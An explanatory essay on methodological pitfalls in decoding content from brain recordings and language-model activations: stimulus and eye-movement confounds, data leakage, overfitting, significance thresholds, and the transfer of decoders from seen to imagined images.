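In *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010), Cerf and colleagues let patients change the picture they were viewing by thinking about it. In each patient's medial temporal lobe, an area involved in memory, they first found four neurons that each responded to a different picture, such as one of Marilyn Monroe or Josh Brolin. In each trial, the patient briefly saw a target picture, then saw an equal blend of the target and one of the other pictures, and tried to bring out the target. Every 100 milliseconds, the software adjusted the blend toward the picture whose neuron was firing faster.

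According to *An extension of the localist representation theory*, twelve patients made the target fully visible on 596 of 864 trials (69 per cent), failed on 202 and ran out of time on 66. *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* points out that success is easy to interpret with so few neurons, because it means the target's neuron fired more or the others fired less.

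However, the stimulus was the same only at the start. As the target became clearer, the picture itself could drive the neuron harder, which would make the target clearer still. This loop would amplify an early lead equally for either picture, so it does not explain why the target won about three times as often as it lost. Something other than attention could still have produced the early lead. The patients had just seen the target, and Sanders reports in *Mind over machine* that some chanted the person's name out loud, so the sound of the name may have helped drive the neuron.

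The success rate fell below a third without the on-screen feedback, according to Scientific American's *'Marilyn Monroe' neuron aids mind control*. Patients may have needed the feedback to find a strategy that worked, or the changing picture may itself have produced some of the decoded activity. The plaid and two-voice experiments are therefore better evidence on whether a decoder reads attention or the stimulus, because participants could not change what was on the screen or coming from the loudspeaker.

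### Lines and colours that the picture lacks

Illusions make what people see differ from the stimulus without any instruction. If two sets of parallel lines meet but are slightly offset, people see an edge running along the line ends, although the picture contains no line there. In *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023) tested whether a decoder trained on ordinary images would recover that edge. They scanned seven people and used 3,200 natural images to train decoders that predict an image-recognition network's activations from the scans. A generator then turned the predicted activations into a picture.

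Cheng and colleagues measured the most prominent orientation in each reconstruction. When the illusory edge was at right angles to the real lines, this orientation was closer to the illusory edge than to the real lines on 61.1 per cent of 275 trials. Random orientations would be closer to the illusory edge about half the time, so the percentage alone is weak evidence. But the orientations clustered around the illusory edge and the real lines, which random ones would not do. When they left out the brain data and gave the generator the network's activations for the picture itself, with noise added, the share fell to nearly zero, so the generator was not adding the edge itself.

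The reconstructions also changed with the strength of the illusion. The illusory orientation was less common when the picture had 3 lines instead of 9 or 19, which also weakens the illusion for people. In all seven participants, it was more common in the part of the picture where people see the edge than elsewhere. In a second illusion, colour seems to spread from short red line segments into the blank area between them. A small gap in the figure weakens or abolishes this effect, and adding the gap removed most of the colour from the reconstructions, even though the red segments were the same.

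The participants did nothing to produce these lines and colours, so the brain may compute them automatically whenever the picture is in view. Cheng and colleagues' results are good evidence that a decoder can recover content that the picture lacks, but not that the person had any control over that content.

### Eye movements that follow attention

When people try to keep their eyes on a dot, they still make small eye movements, whose direction can depend on what they have in mind. Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, found this in a study meant to track imagined gratings over time with magnetoencephalography (MEG). Participants saw a grating at 15, 75 or 135 degrees for about a fifth of a second, then spent eight seconds either holding it in mind or mentally rotating it.

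When participants held the grating in mind, the decoder identified its orientation with about 37 per cent accuracy throughout the delay, where chance was 33.3 per cent. When they mentally rotated it, the decoder's output moved away from the original orientation, so the decoder appeared to be following a mental image.

Mostert and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the horizontal and vertical gaze position from an eye tracker, and got very similar results. Participants had shifted their gaze along the axis of the grating they had in mind, by an average of 0.23 degrees of visual angle, or about 4 millimetres on a screen one metre away. The sustained gaze effect was only marginally significant, but the researchers considered the match close enough that they no longer trusted the MEG result. Mental rotation protects against a leftover trace of the picture, but it did not protect against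 eye movements, because the gaze followed the rotating image through roughly the first 60 degrees.

Eye position can affect a brain decoder in several ways. The front of the eyeball is positively charged and the back negatively charged, so turning the eye changes the signal at MEG and EEG sensors. Turning the eye also shifts the image on the retina, so the visual cortex receives slightly different input. Brain areas that control gaze represent eye position as well. The eyeball's charge doesn't affect fMRI, but the other two effects could. A stimulus that is identical on the screen may therefore differ on the retina, which would violate the design's basic assumption that the input is fixed.

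Quax, Dijkstra and colleagues (2019), in *Eye movements explain decodability during perception and cued attention in MEG*, found the same problem with attention to places. Their 16 participants saw three gratings, one after another, in three of the four quadrants of the screen. A cue in the centre then indicated which grating to recall. The quadrants were empty by then, but a decoder could identify the cued quadrant from MEG 29.1 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent. Decoding from the eye-tracker data was correct 41.0 per cent of the time.

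Quax and colleagues trained the decoder on the period when a grating was visible, which is the usual precaution against learning the cue. This did not guard against eye movements, because participants moved their eyes towards the relevant quadrant in both periods. Training on a simpler condition removes only the confounds that are absent from that condition.

Excluding the four participants who disobeyed the instruction, moving their eyes about 3 degrees after the cue, did not solve the problem either. Among those who kept their eyes nearly still (0.6 degrees of movement on average), the cued quadrant could still be decoded from the eye-tracking data 36.5 per cent of the time. Standard methods for removing eye artefacts from MEG made little difference to the decoding. Electrodes placed around the eyes, a common way to monitor them, showed no significant effect after the cue, so a researcher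 who relied on them would have missed the eye movements. *Linking Cognitive Integrity to Working Memory Dynamics in the Aging Human Brain* also reports that a remembered location could be decoded from gaze during a one-second delay, even though participants were told to fixate.

The most direct check is to run the whole analysis on the gaze data, which can either support or undermine a result. In *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain*, eye signals predicted the choices of some of the 26 participants. The researchers split the group in half by how well eye signals predicted each person's choices. Brain decoding was, if anything, weaker in the half with the more predictive eye signals, whereas one would expect it to be stronger there if eye movements were driving it.

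A researcher can also train the decoder on data in which gaze does not reveal the orientation. Mostert and colleagues did this with separate blocks in which gratings appeared while participants watched a central dot for flicker. The new decoder could read the orientation for only about a second after the grating appeared, not for the whole delay. The longer signal may therefore have come from the eyes, although a decoder trained on passive viewing would also miss a memory that the brain stores in a different form.

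Even if a gaze check finds nothing during passive viewing, eye movements may still carry information during an attention task. Thielen, van Lier and van Gerven (2018), in *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions*, could not decode a grating's orientation from eye movements during passive viewing. A follow-up, *Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation and active viewing*, found systematic eye movements when participants had a task to do.

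### The same passage after two different questions

For language models, the closest equivalent to the plaid is a passage that stays the same while the question changes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before a short passage. They asked the model either to name a property of the text, such as its tense or dialect, or to predict the next word, which it can get right only if it is sensitive to that property. They then applied the J-lens at every token of the passage and recorded where the property's name appeared among the top ten words.

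One passage called for an adjective next. When asked for that word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared anywhere in the readout. When asked for the word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. Tense gave a similar result, with "past" appearing only when the model was asked when the events took place.

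The model's next words fitted the property in every case, so it was using information about tense or part of speech under both questions. The question affected only whether the property's name appeared in the readout. The absence of "past" from a J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the past tense.

Other properties gave different results. In a test with eight passages in various languages, the name of the language appeared about equally often whether the model had to name it or just continue the text. In another test, with eleven passages, the model either continued the text with line breaks in the right places, reported the number of characters in a line, or gave the first letter of the word for that number. Numbers were almost absent from the readout when the model continued the text, more common when it reported the count, and most common when it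 gave the first letter. A researcher therefore can't assume that a property's name appears in the J-lens only when the model is asked for it.

### What plays the part of eye movements

Gurnee and colleagues attribute any difference in the readout to the question alone, because the passage tokens are identical. They are right, but this doesn't explain how the question has its effect. A model has no gaze to shift, and it receives every token of the passage under both questions. However, the question stays in the context, where it can influence how every later token is processed. The full input therefore differs between runs even though the passage is the same, much as an unchanged plaid on a screen can produce a different image on the retina when the eyes move.

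The question may itself suggest the label. The phrase "part of speech" often appears near "noun", "verb" and "adjective" in text, so it could raise all three words whatever the passage says. This is a serious possibility because a mention alone had a large effect in the copying experiments.

The label is also the model's answer to the second question, so "adjective" may appear in the readout during the passage because the model is preparing its answer. The first-letter test helps with this problem because the model wrote only a letter such as "F", not the number. But the tally of positions included any two-digit number or number word, correct or not, so a question about counting could have made numbers in general more likely to appear. Changing the number in the activations changed the model's answer, which is better evidence that the particular number matters.

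Another of Gurnee and colleagues' examples tests more directly whether words appear in the readout only because the prompt mentions them. The model read a record of past choices between A and B, the last of which was A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Words like "repeat" were prominent in the readout after "happy", and words like "switch" after "sad". Both prompts named both strategies, so mention alone can't explain the difference. But the prompts also differed in the emotion word, and "happy" may itself be associated with continuing as before.

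The brain studies suggest some further controls for the paired questions. These are proposals, not tests from the sources above. The simplest is to vary the passage as well as the question. Suppose that "adjective" appears at 6 of 20 positions in a passage that calls for an adjective when the question asks for the part of speech, and at none when it asks for the next word. If "adjective" also appears at 5 of 20 positions in a passage that calls for a noun, and again at none under the next-word question, most of the effect comes from the question. The part that depends on both is

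(6 − 5) − (0 − 0) = 1 position.

A stricter version puts both questions in every prompt, numbered 1 and 2, followed by an instruction to answer only one of them, and then the passage. The conditions then differ by a single digit. The tester would swap the questions' numbers on half the trials, much as Kamitani and Tong reversed the colours of their dot.

Decoding from the question alone is the equivalent of decoding from the eye tracker. The tester keeps the question, replaces the passage with text that gives no clue to the property, and counts how often each label appears. To avoid decoding an answer the model is preparing to write, the tester can ask a question that requires the model to work out the label but not to write it. For example, the question could be whether the name of the next word's part of speech has more than five letters. The model would need to work out "adjective" or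 "noun", but would write only "yes" or "no".

A question placed after the passage can't change the activations on the passage tokens, because each token draws only on earlier ones. Comparing those activations across different questions can still check the software, since any difference is a mistake in the analysis. Harrison and Tong's late cue therefore has no direct equivalent in a model, and a researcher would have to look for the effect of a late question at the question's own tokens or later ones.

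## Fitting a decoder without fitting noise or leaks

A researcher who has controlled for the stimulus, the cue and eye movements can still get a misleading result when fitting the decoder. Suppose the researcher has 200 labelled texts and, for each, an activation of 4,096 numbers from a language model. A linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant to adjust, but only 200 labels to match. It can therefore match any labels, even random ones, unless some activations are exact combinations of others, which is rare for different texts.

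A probe can reach 100 per cent on its training texts even if the labels came from coin flips, so that score is no evidence that the activations carry the content. Suppose a probe has two weights and is trained on two texts, with activations (2, 1) and (1, 3). Weights of 0.4 and 0.2 give both texts a score of +1, while weights of 0.8 and −0.6 give the first +1 and the second −1. Reversing the signs of the weights produces the other two labellings. In the same way, 200 texts have 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings, and some set of weights fits each of them perfectly.

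Penalising large weights reduces this overfitting, as does compressing the data first, which Gauthier and Levy did with their brain scans. But the researcher still needs to test the probe on texts that weren't used to fit it to find out how much overfitting remains.

### How many correct answers are enough

A probe can also do well on new texts by luck. If the test set has 40 texts, half in each category, the probability of guessing at least k correctly is

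P(k or more) = [C(40, k) + C(40, k+1) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of 40. The probability is 0.077 for 25 correct answers and 0.040 for 26. A researcher who uses the conventional threshold of 0.05 therefore needs 26, or 65 per cent. The requirement falls slowly as the test set grows.

| Test items, two equal categories | Correct answers needed for p < 0.05 | Accuracy |
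|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 269 | 53.8% |

*Exceeding chance level by chance* (Combrisson and Jerbi, 2015) includes a widely applicable table of this kind. It is easy to misread because a decoder has to exceed the listed figure, not just reach it. The entry for 40 trials is 62.5 per cent, or 25 correct answers, so a decoder needs at least 26.

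They also tested three common classifiers on 100 sets of random numbers, each divided into arbitrary classes. They used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. With two classes and fewer than 100 samples, some accuracies reached 70 per cent. Changing the number of parts or repeating the procedure made little difference, but testing on one sample at a time made the scores more variable. Real recordings from before a stimulus appeared, when there was nothing to decode, gave similar results.

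The formula assumes independent test results, but cross-validation breaks this assumption because the training sets overlap. According to teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the average score for guessing is still correct under cross-validation, but the spread is not binomial. A permutation test avoids the problem by repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels. If the real labels score higher than all 99 shuffles, p is 1/100.

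### The images that came in blocks

Neither test protects against leakage, which is information shared by the training and test data that lets a decoder score well without reading the intended content. A dispute over electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp, shows how large the effect can be. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported using EEG to identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with 82.9 per cent accuracy, where chance is 2.5 per cent.

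Six people each saw 2,000 images for half a second per image. All 50 images of one kind of object appeared in a single block, and the researchers divided the EEG recordings from every block between the training and test sets. EEG signals change slowly, so recordings made close together tend to resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. A decoder could have used this resemblance to identify the block, and therefore the kind of object.

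Li, Johansen and colleagues tested this explanation in *Training on the test set?* (2018), later published as *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2021). Running the original code on the original data gave 93.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was still 92.9 per cent when the decoder saw only one randomly chosen millisecond of each recording, so it did not need to follow the brain's response to an image over time.

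When Li and colleagues tested the decoder on people it had not been trained on, accuracy dropped to 2.7 per cent. Differences between people could explain part of the drop. The researchers could not hold out a block from the same person instead, because each kind of object appeared in only one block.

They therefore made new recordings of one person, first with the images in blocks of one kind of object and then with all 40 kinds mixed at random. When they didn't filter out slow signals, a linear classifier scored 100 per cent on the blocked images and 2.7 per cent on the mixed ones. Then they gave all the images in each mixed block the same false label, as if the block had contained only one kind of object. Accuracy went back up to 100 per cent, although the labels had nothing to do with the images.

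Spampinato's group disagreed in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They argued that the resemblance between neighbouring recordings lasts seconds rather than minutes, and that rapidly mixing images suppresses the brain signals a decoder needs. When they repeated the false-label test, they found accuracy inflated by less than 10 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in Li's data.

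In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put EEG caps on ten watermelons, recorded each for over an hour, and labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had been looking at Spampinato's 40 blocks of images. A simple neural network identified the labelled image 88.8 per cent of the time. When they applied the same false labels to recordings of people listening to speech, accuracy was 69.8 per cent.

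Xu and colleagues explain this with a formula, which for separate stretches of recording is

P(label | recording) = sum over stretches of P(label | stretch) × P(stretch | recording)

If every stretch has one label, a decoder that can tell which stretch a recording came from can get the label right without any information about the content. Filtering doesn't reliably prevent this, because Xu and colleagues could do it in every frequency band. The watermelon recordings don't show how much of the original 82.9 per cent came from drift. But a decoder scored 88.8 per cent on them under the same design, so a high score under that design isn't evidence that the decoder reads what people see. Xu and colleagues also point out that other studies have decoded images from EEG without relying on this leak.

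### Scores that depend on the split

EEG could one day help a hearing aid amplify the speaker that its user is listening to. To identify that speaker, some decoders classify short stretches of EEG by the direction of attention, such as left or right. Rotaru, Geirnaert and colleagues, in *EEG-based decoding of the spatial focus of auditory attention*, recorded 16 people as they listened to one of two speakers, one on each side. There were two ten-minute trials in each of four visual conditions, and the speakers swapped sides halfway through every trial.

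Rotaru and colleagues' decoder used combinations of electrodes whose signal power differed most between attention to the left and to the right. When they randomly split one-minute segments of the trials between training and test sets, the median accuracy was 64 to 71 per cent, depending on the condition. When they trained on one whole trial and tested on the other, it was 41 to 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. In the second test, the decoder was also trained on less data, 10 minutes instead of about 15, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

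Rotaru and colleagues then had an algorithm sort the recordings from each held-out trial into two groups without using labels. After they used the true labels to decide which group was left and which was right, the groups matched the attended side 65 to 77 per cent of the time. They took this as a sign that the decoder still separated the two directions. However, participants attended to one side for the first five minutes and to the other for the last five, so a slow drift could have produced the same groups. The published study, *What are we really decoding?* (2024), more cautiously concludes that even a simple linear decoder can overfit to eye gaze and to "trial fingerprints", which are features specific to one recording.

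*Linear stimulus reconstruction works* (Geirnaert, Rotaru and colleagues, 2024) ruled out two explanations for the poor results, that participants hadn't followed the right speaker and that there was too little data, by applying another method to the same recordings. This method uses the EEG to reconstruct how the loudness of the attended speech rose and fell, then picks the speaker whose speech matches the reconstruction better. It worked in every condition with whole trials held out, and also on new participants. It is probably less vulnerable to slow drift because drift is unlikely to match the rapid changes in one speaker's loudness better than the other's.

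Holding out whole trials does not always prevent leaks. In *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design in EEG recordings*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared experiments with four possible directions of attention. In the older data, the direction stayed the same for ten trials in a row, and a neural network reached 92.3 per cent on held-out trials. In new data, where the direction varied from trial to trial, the same kind of network reached 29.1 per cent, against a chance level of 25 per cent. Yan and colleagues also relabelled the new trials by their order in the session, giving the first ten one label and the next ten another. A different network reached 64.1 per cent on these meaningless labels.

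Some of the drop could be a real loss of signal, because the two datasets came from different recording sessions and brain responses were more consistent when the direction stayed the same. But a decoder could predict the meaningless labels only because neighbouring trials resembled each other. Speech reconstruction worked about equally well under both designs.

### Choosing the best result after seeing the test

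The test data can also leak into the researcher's choices. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, or "double dipping", as using the same data to select what to test and then to test it. In fMRI, a researcher might pick the voxels that best separate faces from houses across all trials, then report how well those voxels do so on the same trials.

Suppose a scan has 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and the researcher uses each one to guess the category on 40 trials. Each voxel has a 4 per cent chance of giving at least 26 correct guesses, so about 400 will pass the threshold from the table above. The best one will typically give about 32, or 80 per cent. Splitting the trials into training and test sets after choosing voxels this way doesn't help, because the test trials have already influenced the choice.

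For language models, the equivalent is choosing the layer, token position or decision threshold that scores best on the test set. If a researcher tests probes on all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL with 40 texts and reports the best layer, the chance of at least one significant result from noise alone is 86 per cent, assuming the layers' scores are independent. The real figure is lower because the layers all add to the same residual stream, so their scores are related. Trying several token positions raises it.

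The threshold matters too. In the face-house example at the start, the decoder got four of six test trials right with the threshold at 0. Moving it to −1.5 would raise that to five, but choosing that value requires seeing the test labels.

This kind of selection can be unintentional. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study that openly reported choosing its time windows after looking at the differences between conditions, but more often researchers alternate between plots and "preliminary" tests for months and lose track of which came first. Researchers can easily make the same mistake when they plot probe accuracy by layer.

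### Splitting texts by what they share

A language model's activations don't drift over an afternoon, but texts can share a template, topic, source or author. Xu's formula applies equally well with "author" in place of "stretch". The procedure below adapts the lessons of the EEG studies to activations.

Suppose ten authors each wrote 20 texts, five of them only honest texts and the other five only deceptive ones. If the researcher splits the 200 texts at random, every author will probably appear in both the training and the test set. A probe that recognises the author's style in 80 per cent of the test texts, and guesses on the rest, will score

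0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

or 90 per cent, with no information about deception. The researcher should therefore put all of an author's texts on the same side of the split. The same goes for paraphrases of one text, and for activations taken from different tokens of the same text.

Splitting by author isn't enough if texts also share templates and topics. With ten templates and ten topics in every combination, the researcher can hold out two of each. That leaves 64 combinations for training and 4 for testing. The other 32, which pair a held-out template or topic with a training one, are discarded. This loses a lot of data, but otherwise a probe that has learned a topic's vocabulary can still use it on the test set.

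No train-test split can fix a dataset in which the label always matches the source, for example if all the honest texts come from an encyclopaedia and all the deceptive ones from a forum. The researcher has to collect both honest and deceptive texts from each source. Spampinato's data had the same problem because each kind of object had its own block. Even with a careful split, the test measures performance only on texts like those in the dataset, so a probe may still fail on new kinds of data.

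Grouping also changes how much evidence a test provides. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found that 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* treated related observations as independent, and another 36 per cent may have done so. If two authors wrote all 40 test texts, the texts are related, so the binomial calculation, which assumes independence, would overstate the evidence from 26 correct answers.

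### Nested validation and shuffled groups

A researcher can choose the layer and threshold without using the test data by nested validation, which puts one split inside another. Suppose now that each of the ten authors wrote both honest and deceptive texts. The researcher sets two authors aside and chooses the layer and threshold using only the other eight, repeatedly training on six and checking on two. The researcher then fits the chosen probe on all eight and tests it once on the two set aside. The researcher repeats the whole procedure with a different pair set aside each time and averages the five test scores.

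The five rounds may choose different layers, so their average measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The researcher should therefore repeat the whole procedure for every shuffle of the labels in a permutation test. Testing shuffled labels only on the layer that did best with the real labels would make chance performance look too low.

How to shuffle the labels also depends on who wrote the texts. If each author wrote both kinds, the researcher can shuffle labels within each author's texts. If each author has only one label, the researcher should shuffle labels between authors, keeping the same label on all of an author's texts. With ten authors, five per label, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Swapping "honest" and "deceptive" throughout gives the same accuracy, so only 126 of these differ, and the smallest possible p is 1/126, or about 0.008. With six authors,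 three per label, it would be 1/10, so no result could be significant, however many texts each author wrote.

Shuffling individual labels would not have revealed the leak in the watermelon recordings. Shuffling breaks the link between labels and stretches of recording, so a decoder would score near chance on the shuffled labels, and its score on the original false labels would look highly significant. Li's false block labels and Yan's labels assigned by order did reveal the leak, because they changed the labels but kept whole blocks together. The equivalent test for a probe is to give each author or template an arbitrary label and keep the original split. If the probe still scores well, the split leaks.

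### Control tasks with random labels

A related check was developed for probes of grammar. The concern was that a probe could learn a word's part of speech by memorising it: if "walk" is a verb in the training set, the probe need only recognise "walk" in the test set. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed giving every distinct word a random part of speech and using that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They then defined

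selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe that scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 per cent on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 96 and 71 has a selectivity of 25. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but its score is harder to explain by memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that in predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

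Later work questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) pointed out that a lookup table can solve the control task for every word in the training set. Real part-of-speech tagging is harder because the same word can have different parts of speech in different sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model, so it also depends on the activations. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that the activations make individual words easy to recognise.

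Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tagging, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That conclusion is too strong if the data leak. A probe that recognises authors could score 90 per cent on honest and deceptive texts and near chance when each text is given a random label, so it would look highly selective without detecting deception.

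### A baseline that sees only the text

A better check for this kind of leak is to leave out the activations and predict the label from the text. The averaged word vectors that He and colleagues used as a control were one such baseline. The researcher can start with a word-count classifier, then try a separate language model that predicts the label from the text. Each baseline should use the same training and test texts as the probe. Its input should contain everything in the model's context up to and including the token where the researcher took the activation, including hidden instructions and the model's own earlier output.

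If the baseline does as well as the probe, the activations may still carry the content, but the probe's score is not evidence of anything beyond what can be predicted from the text. A baseline that uses word counts can't work out that 3² − 2 is seven, while one that uses a calculator can, so a researcher who reports that a probe beat "the text" should specify which baseline it beat.

The difference in accuracy between the probe and the baseline also needs a significance test. Suppose the probe gets 83 of 100 independent test texts right and the baseline gets 75. If the probe alone is right on 14 texts and the baseline alone on 6, only those 20 texts distinguish them. If the two were equally good, the probe would be right on at least 14 of the 20 about 5.8 per cent of the time. An eight-point lead on 100 texts is therefore not quite significant at the 0.05 level, even though 83 per cent is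 far above chance.

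## Testing decoders trained on seen images on imagined ones

Even a careful split between training and test data measures only how well a decoder works on more data of the same kind. Researchers who want to decode imagined pictures usually have to train on a different kind of data, because a person in a scanner can look at thousands of photographs but can memorise and imagine far fewer. Researchers also know what each photograph showed, but can't check exactly what a person imagined. They usually use cross-decoding, which means training a decoder in one condition, such as seeing, and testing it in another, such as imagining. Researchers who train a language-model probe on artificial examples and use it on real conversations rely on the same kind of transfer.

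### What success and failure can show

Cross-decoding partly guards against a decoder detecting the cue instead of the imagined picture. If the cue for what to imagine is an arbitrary letter, a decoder trained only on seen pictures can't have learned which letter goes with which picture.

This protection is weaker when the cue describes the content. In *Mind captioning*, researchers trained decoders on scans of people watching videos, then used them to generate descriptions of videos that people recalled. For the participants who did best, the generated descriptions identified the right video out of 100 nearly 40 per cent of the time, where chance is 1 per cent. But a verbal description told participants which video to recall. A decoder trained to predict the meaning of videos might also pick up the meaning of this cue, which may account for some of the score.

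Successful transfer also doesn't show that seeing and imagining use the same neurons. Each voxel combines signals from many neurons, so imagery could depend on separate circuits in the same region, as Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) point out in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*.

A decoder's failure on imagined images is even harder to interpret than its success. According to *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, mental images are fleeting, and most people leave out many low-level details when they freely imagine a scene. A decoder may therefore miss a detail because the participant never imagined it. It can also fail because the signal is weaker during imagery, or because it relies on brain activity that only seeing produces.

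A toy example shows how this can reverse the ranking of two decoders. Suppose that a seen face raises the first decoder's output by 2 units, a seen house lowers it by 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. This decoder gets 97.7 per cent of seen pictures right. If imagining a picture halves the signal and leaves the noise unchanged, the decoder gets 84.1 per cent of imagined pictures right.

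The second decoder also uses voxels that respond to fine detail. For seen pictures, these double the signal to 4 units but raise the noise only to √2 (about 1.41), so accuracy rises to 99.8 per cent. If imagined pictures lack fine detail, the extra voxels add noise but no signal, and accuracy on imagined pictures is 76.0 per cent. The second decoder then does worse than the first on imagined pictures, even though its weights are the best possible for seen ones.

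### Five decoders and 18 imagined items

In *NSD-Imagery*, Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on real decoders. They extended the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people had looked at thousands of photographs during fMRI scans. All eight returned for one more session and saw or imagined 18 targets. Six were simple (four tilted bars and two crosses) and six were complex (an artwork and five natural scenes from NSD that participants had recognised well in the original sessions). The other six were words for concepts, such as "stripes", "banana" and "mammal".

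Before the scan, participants memorised a different letter for each of the 18 items. In the vision runs, a picture and a letter appeared together for three seconds, and participants judged whether they matched. In the imagery runs, only the letter appeared, inside an empty frame. Participants spent three seconds picturing the item in the frame, then pressed a button to report whether the image was vivid. A third task, in which they looked for the item in a rapid series of pictures, is not part of the recommended benchmark. Each participant completed 576 trials, imagining each item 16 times and seeing each picture 8 times in the vision runs.

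Kneeland and colleagues compared five decoders: MindEye1, MindEye2, Brain Diffuser, iCNN and a method by Takagi and colleagues. Each one uses a brain scan to predict the features that a neural network computes for an image, then builds a picture from those features. All five were trained only on the original NSD photographs, excluding the set that the five natural scenes came from. The test used the four participants who completed all 40 original sessions.

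The researchers then recruited 500 people online to judge the reconstructions. In the main task, a rater saw the target and two reconstructions, one from a scan for that target and one from a scan for another item of the same type. The rater then chose the reconstruction more like the target. Takagi and colleagues' method scored near 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, on both seen and imagined items. The table gives the other four decoders' scores, averaged over the simple and complex pictures. It leaves out the concept words because they had no single picture for participants to see.

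| Decoder | How it maps scans to features | Seen pictures | The same pictures, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye1 | Deep network | 84.3% | 76.6% |
| MindEye2 | Deep network | 83.1% | 57.5% |
| Brain Diffuser | Ridge regression | 80.1% | 75.5% |
| iCNN | Ridge regression | 74.5% | 68.4% |

Ridge regression is a linear method that penalises large weights. Kneeland and colleagues concluded that a decoder's performance on imagined images is largely decoupled from its performance on seen ones, and that simple linear decoders transfer better than complex ones, which tend to overfit the visual training data.

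The first conclusion depends heavily on MindEye2. Without it, the other three decoders rank in the same order on seen and imagined images. MindEye2's result is enough to show that the best decoder for seen images may be a poor choice for imagined ones, but four decoders are too few to measure how closely performance on the two is related.

The evidence for linear decoders is also mixed. Their scores fell by about 5 and 6 points from seen to imagined images, while the deep networks' scores fell by about 8 and 26. But MindEye1, a deep network, still scored highest on imagined pictures. Brain Diffuser, a linear decoder, overtook it only when the concept words were included, by 74.0 to 73.0 per cent. In a separate test on one participant, extra training data improved the linear decoders' performance on imagined images more consistently than the deep networks'.

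For Brain Diffuser, going from photographs to simple shapes was a bigger obstacle than going from seeing to imagining. Raters picked the right reconstruction for 82.7 per cent of imagined complex pictures, but for only 71.8 per cent of seen bars and crosses. NSD contains only natural scenes, and decoders often rendered a bar at the right angle but filled it with meaningless scenery.

### The same session, read more optimistically

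A year earlier, the same group had reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same scanning session. In *fMRI vision reconstruction methods robustly generalize to mental imagery*, Kneeland, St-Yves and colleagues (2024) tested MindEye1, MindEye2 and Brain Diffuser on the simple and complex pictures, along with versions of MindEye1 and Brain Diffuser that had an added step to refine the reconstructions. They predicted that better decoders of seen images would probably also be better at decoding imagined ones.

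The researchers' main evidence was a correlation of 0.56 between raters' scores for seen and imagined reconstructions. In one task, 266 raters scored how closely each kind resembled the target. The researchers left out MindEye2 and averaged the ratings for each picture and decoder, leaving 48 data points from 12 pictures and four decoders. In the 2025 paper, they calculated the correlation separately for each decoder, using 480 data points, and got 0.13 to 0.22.

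The two results may be compatible, because averaging removes random variation between ratings and so tends to raise a correlation. But neither result helps much in choosing a decoder. They mainly show that pictures which reconstruct well when seen also tend to reconstruct well when imagined. This can be true for every decoder even if the best one on seen images is the worst on imagined ones. Leaving out MindEye2 also removed the one clear counterexample.

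The 2024 paper also takes the correlation of 0.56 to mean that imagined reconstructions were more than half as similar to the target as seen ones. A correlation can't show this, because halving every score for the imagined reconstructions would leave the correlation unchanged.

Both papers used the same brain data, but the earlier one excluded MindEye2 because it failed, while the later one reported that failure as its main finding. In 2025, Kneeland and colleagues still expected progress on seen images to help with imagined ones, but they expected the amount of help to depend heavily on the decoder's design.

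### Which of MIRAGE's design choices helped

Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, then built a decoder specifically for imagined images, again fitting it only to scans of people looking at photographs. It uses ridge regression, which finds weights w and a constant b that minimise

‖Xw + b − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here X contains the scans, y contains the true values of a feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, so noise in one voxel has less effect on the prediction.

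The researchers set λ to 100,000 after testing a range of values on imagery scans from the four NSD participants they weren't using for the reconstructions. Those participants had imagined the same 18 items, so the decoder's development drew slightly on imagined images, though choosing a single number this way leaves little room for overfitting.

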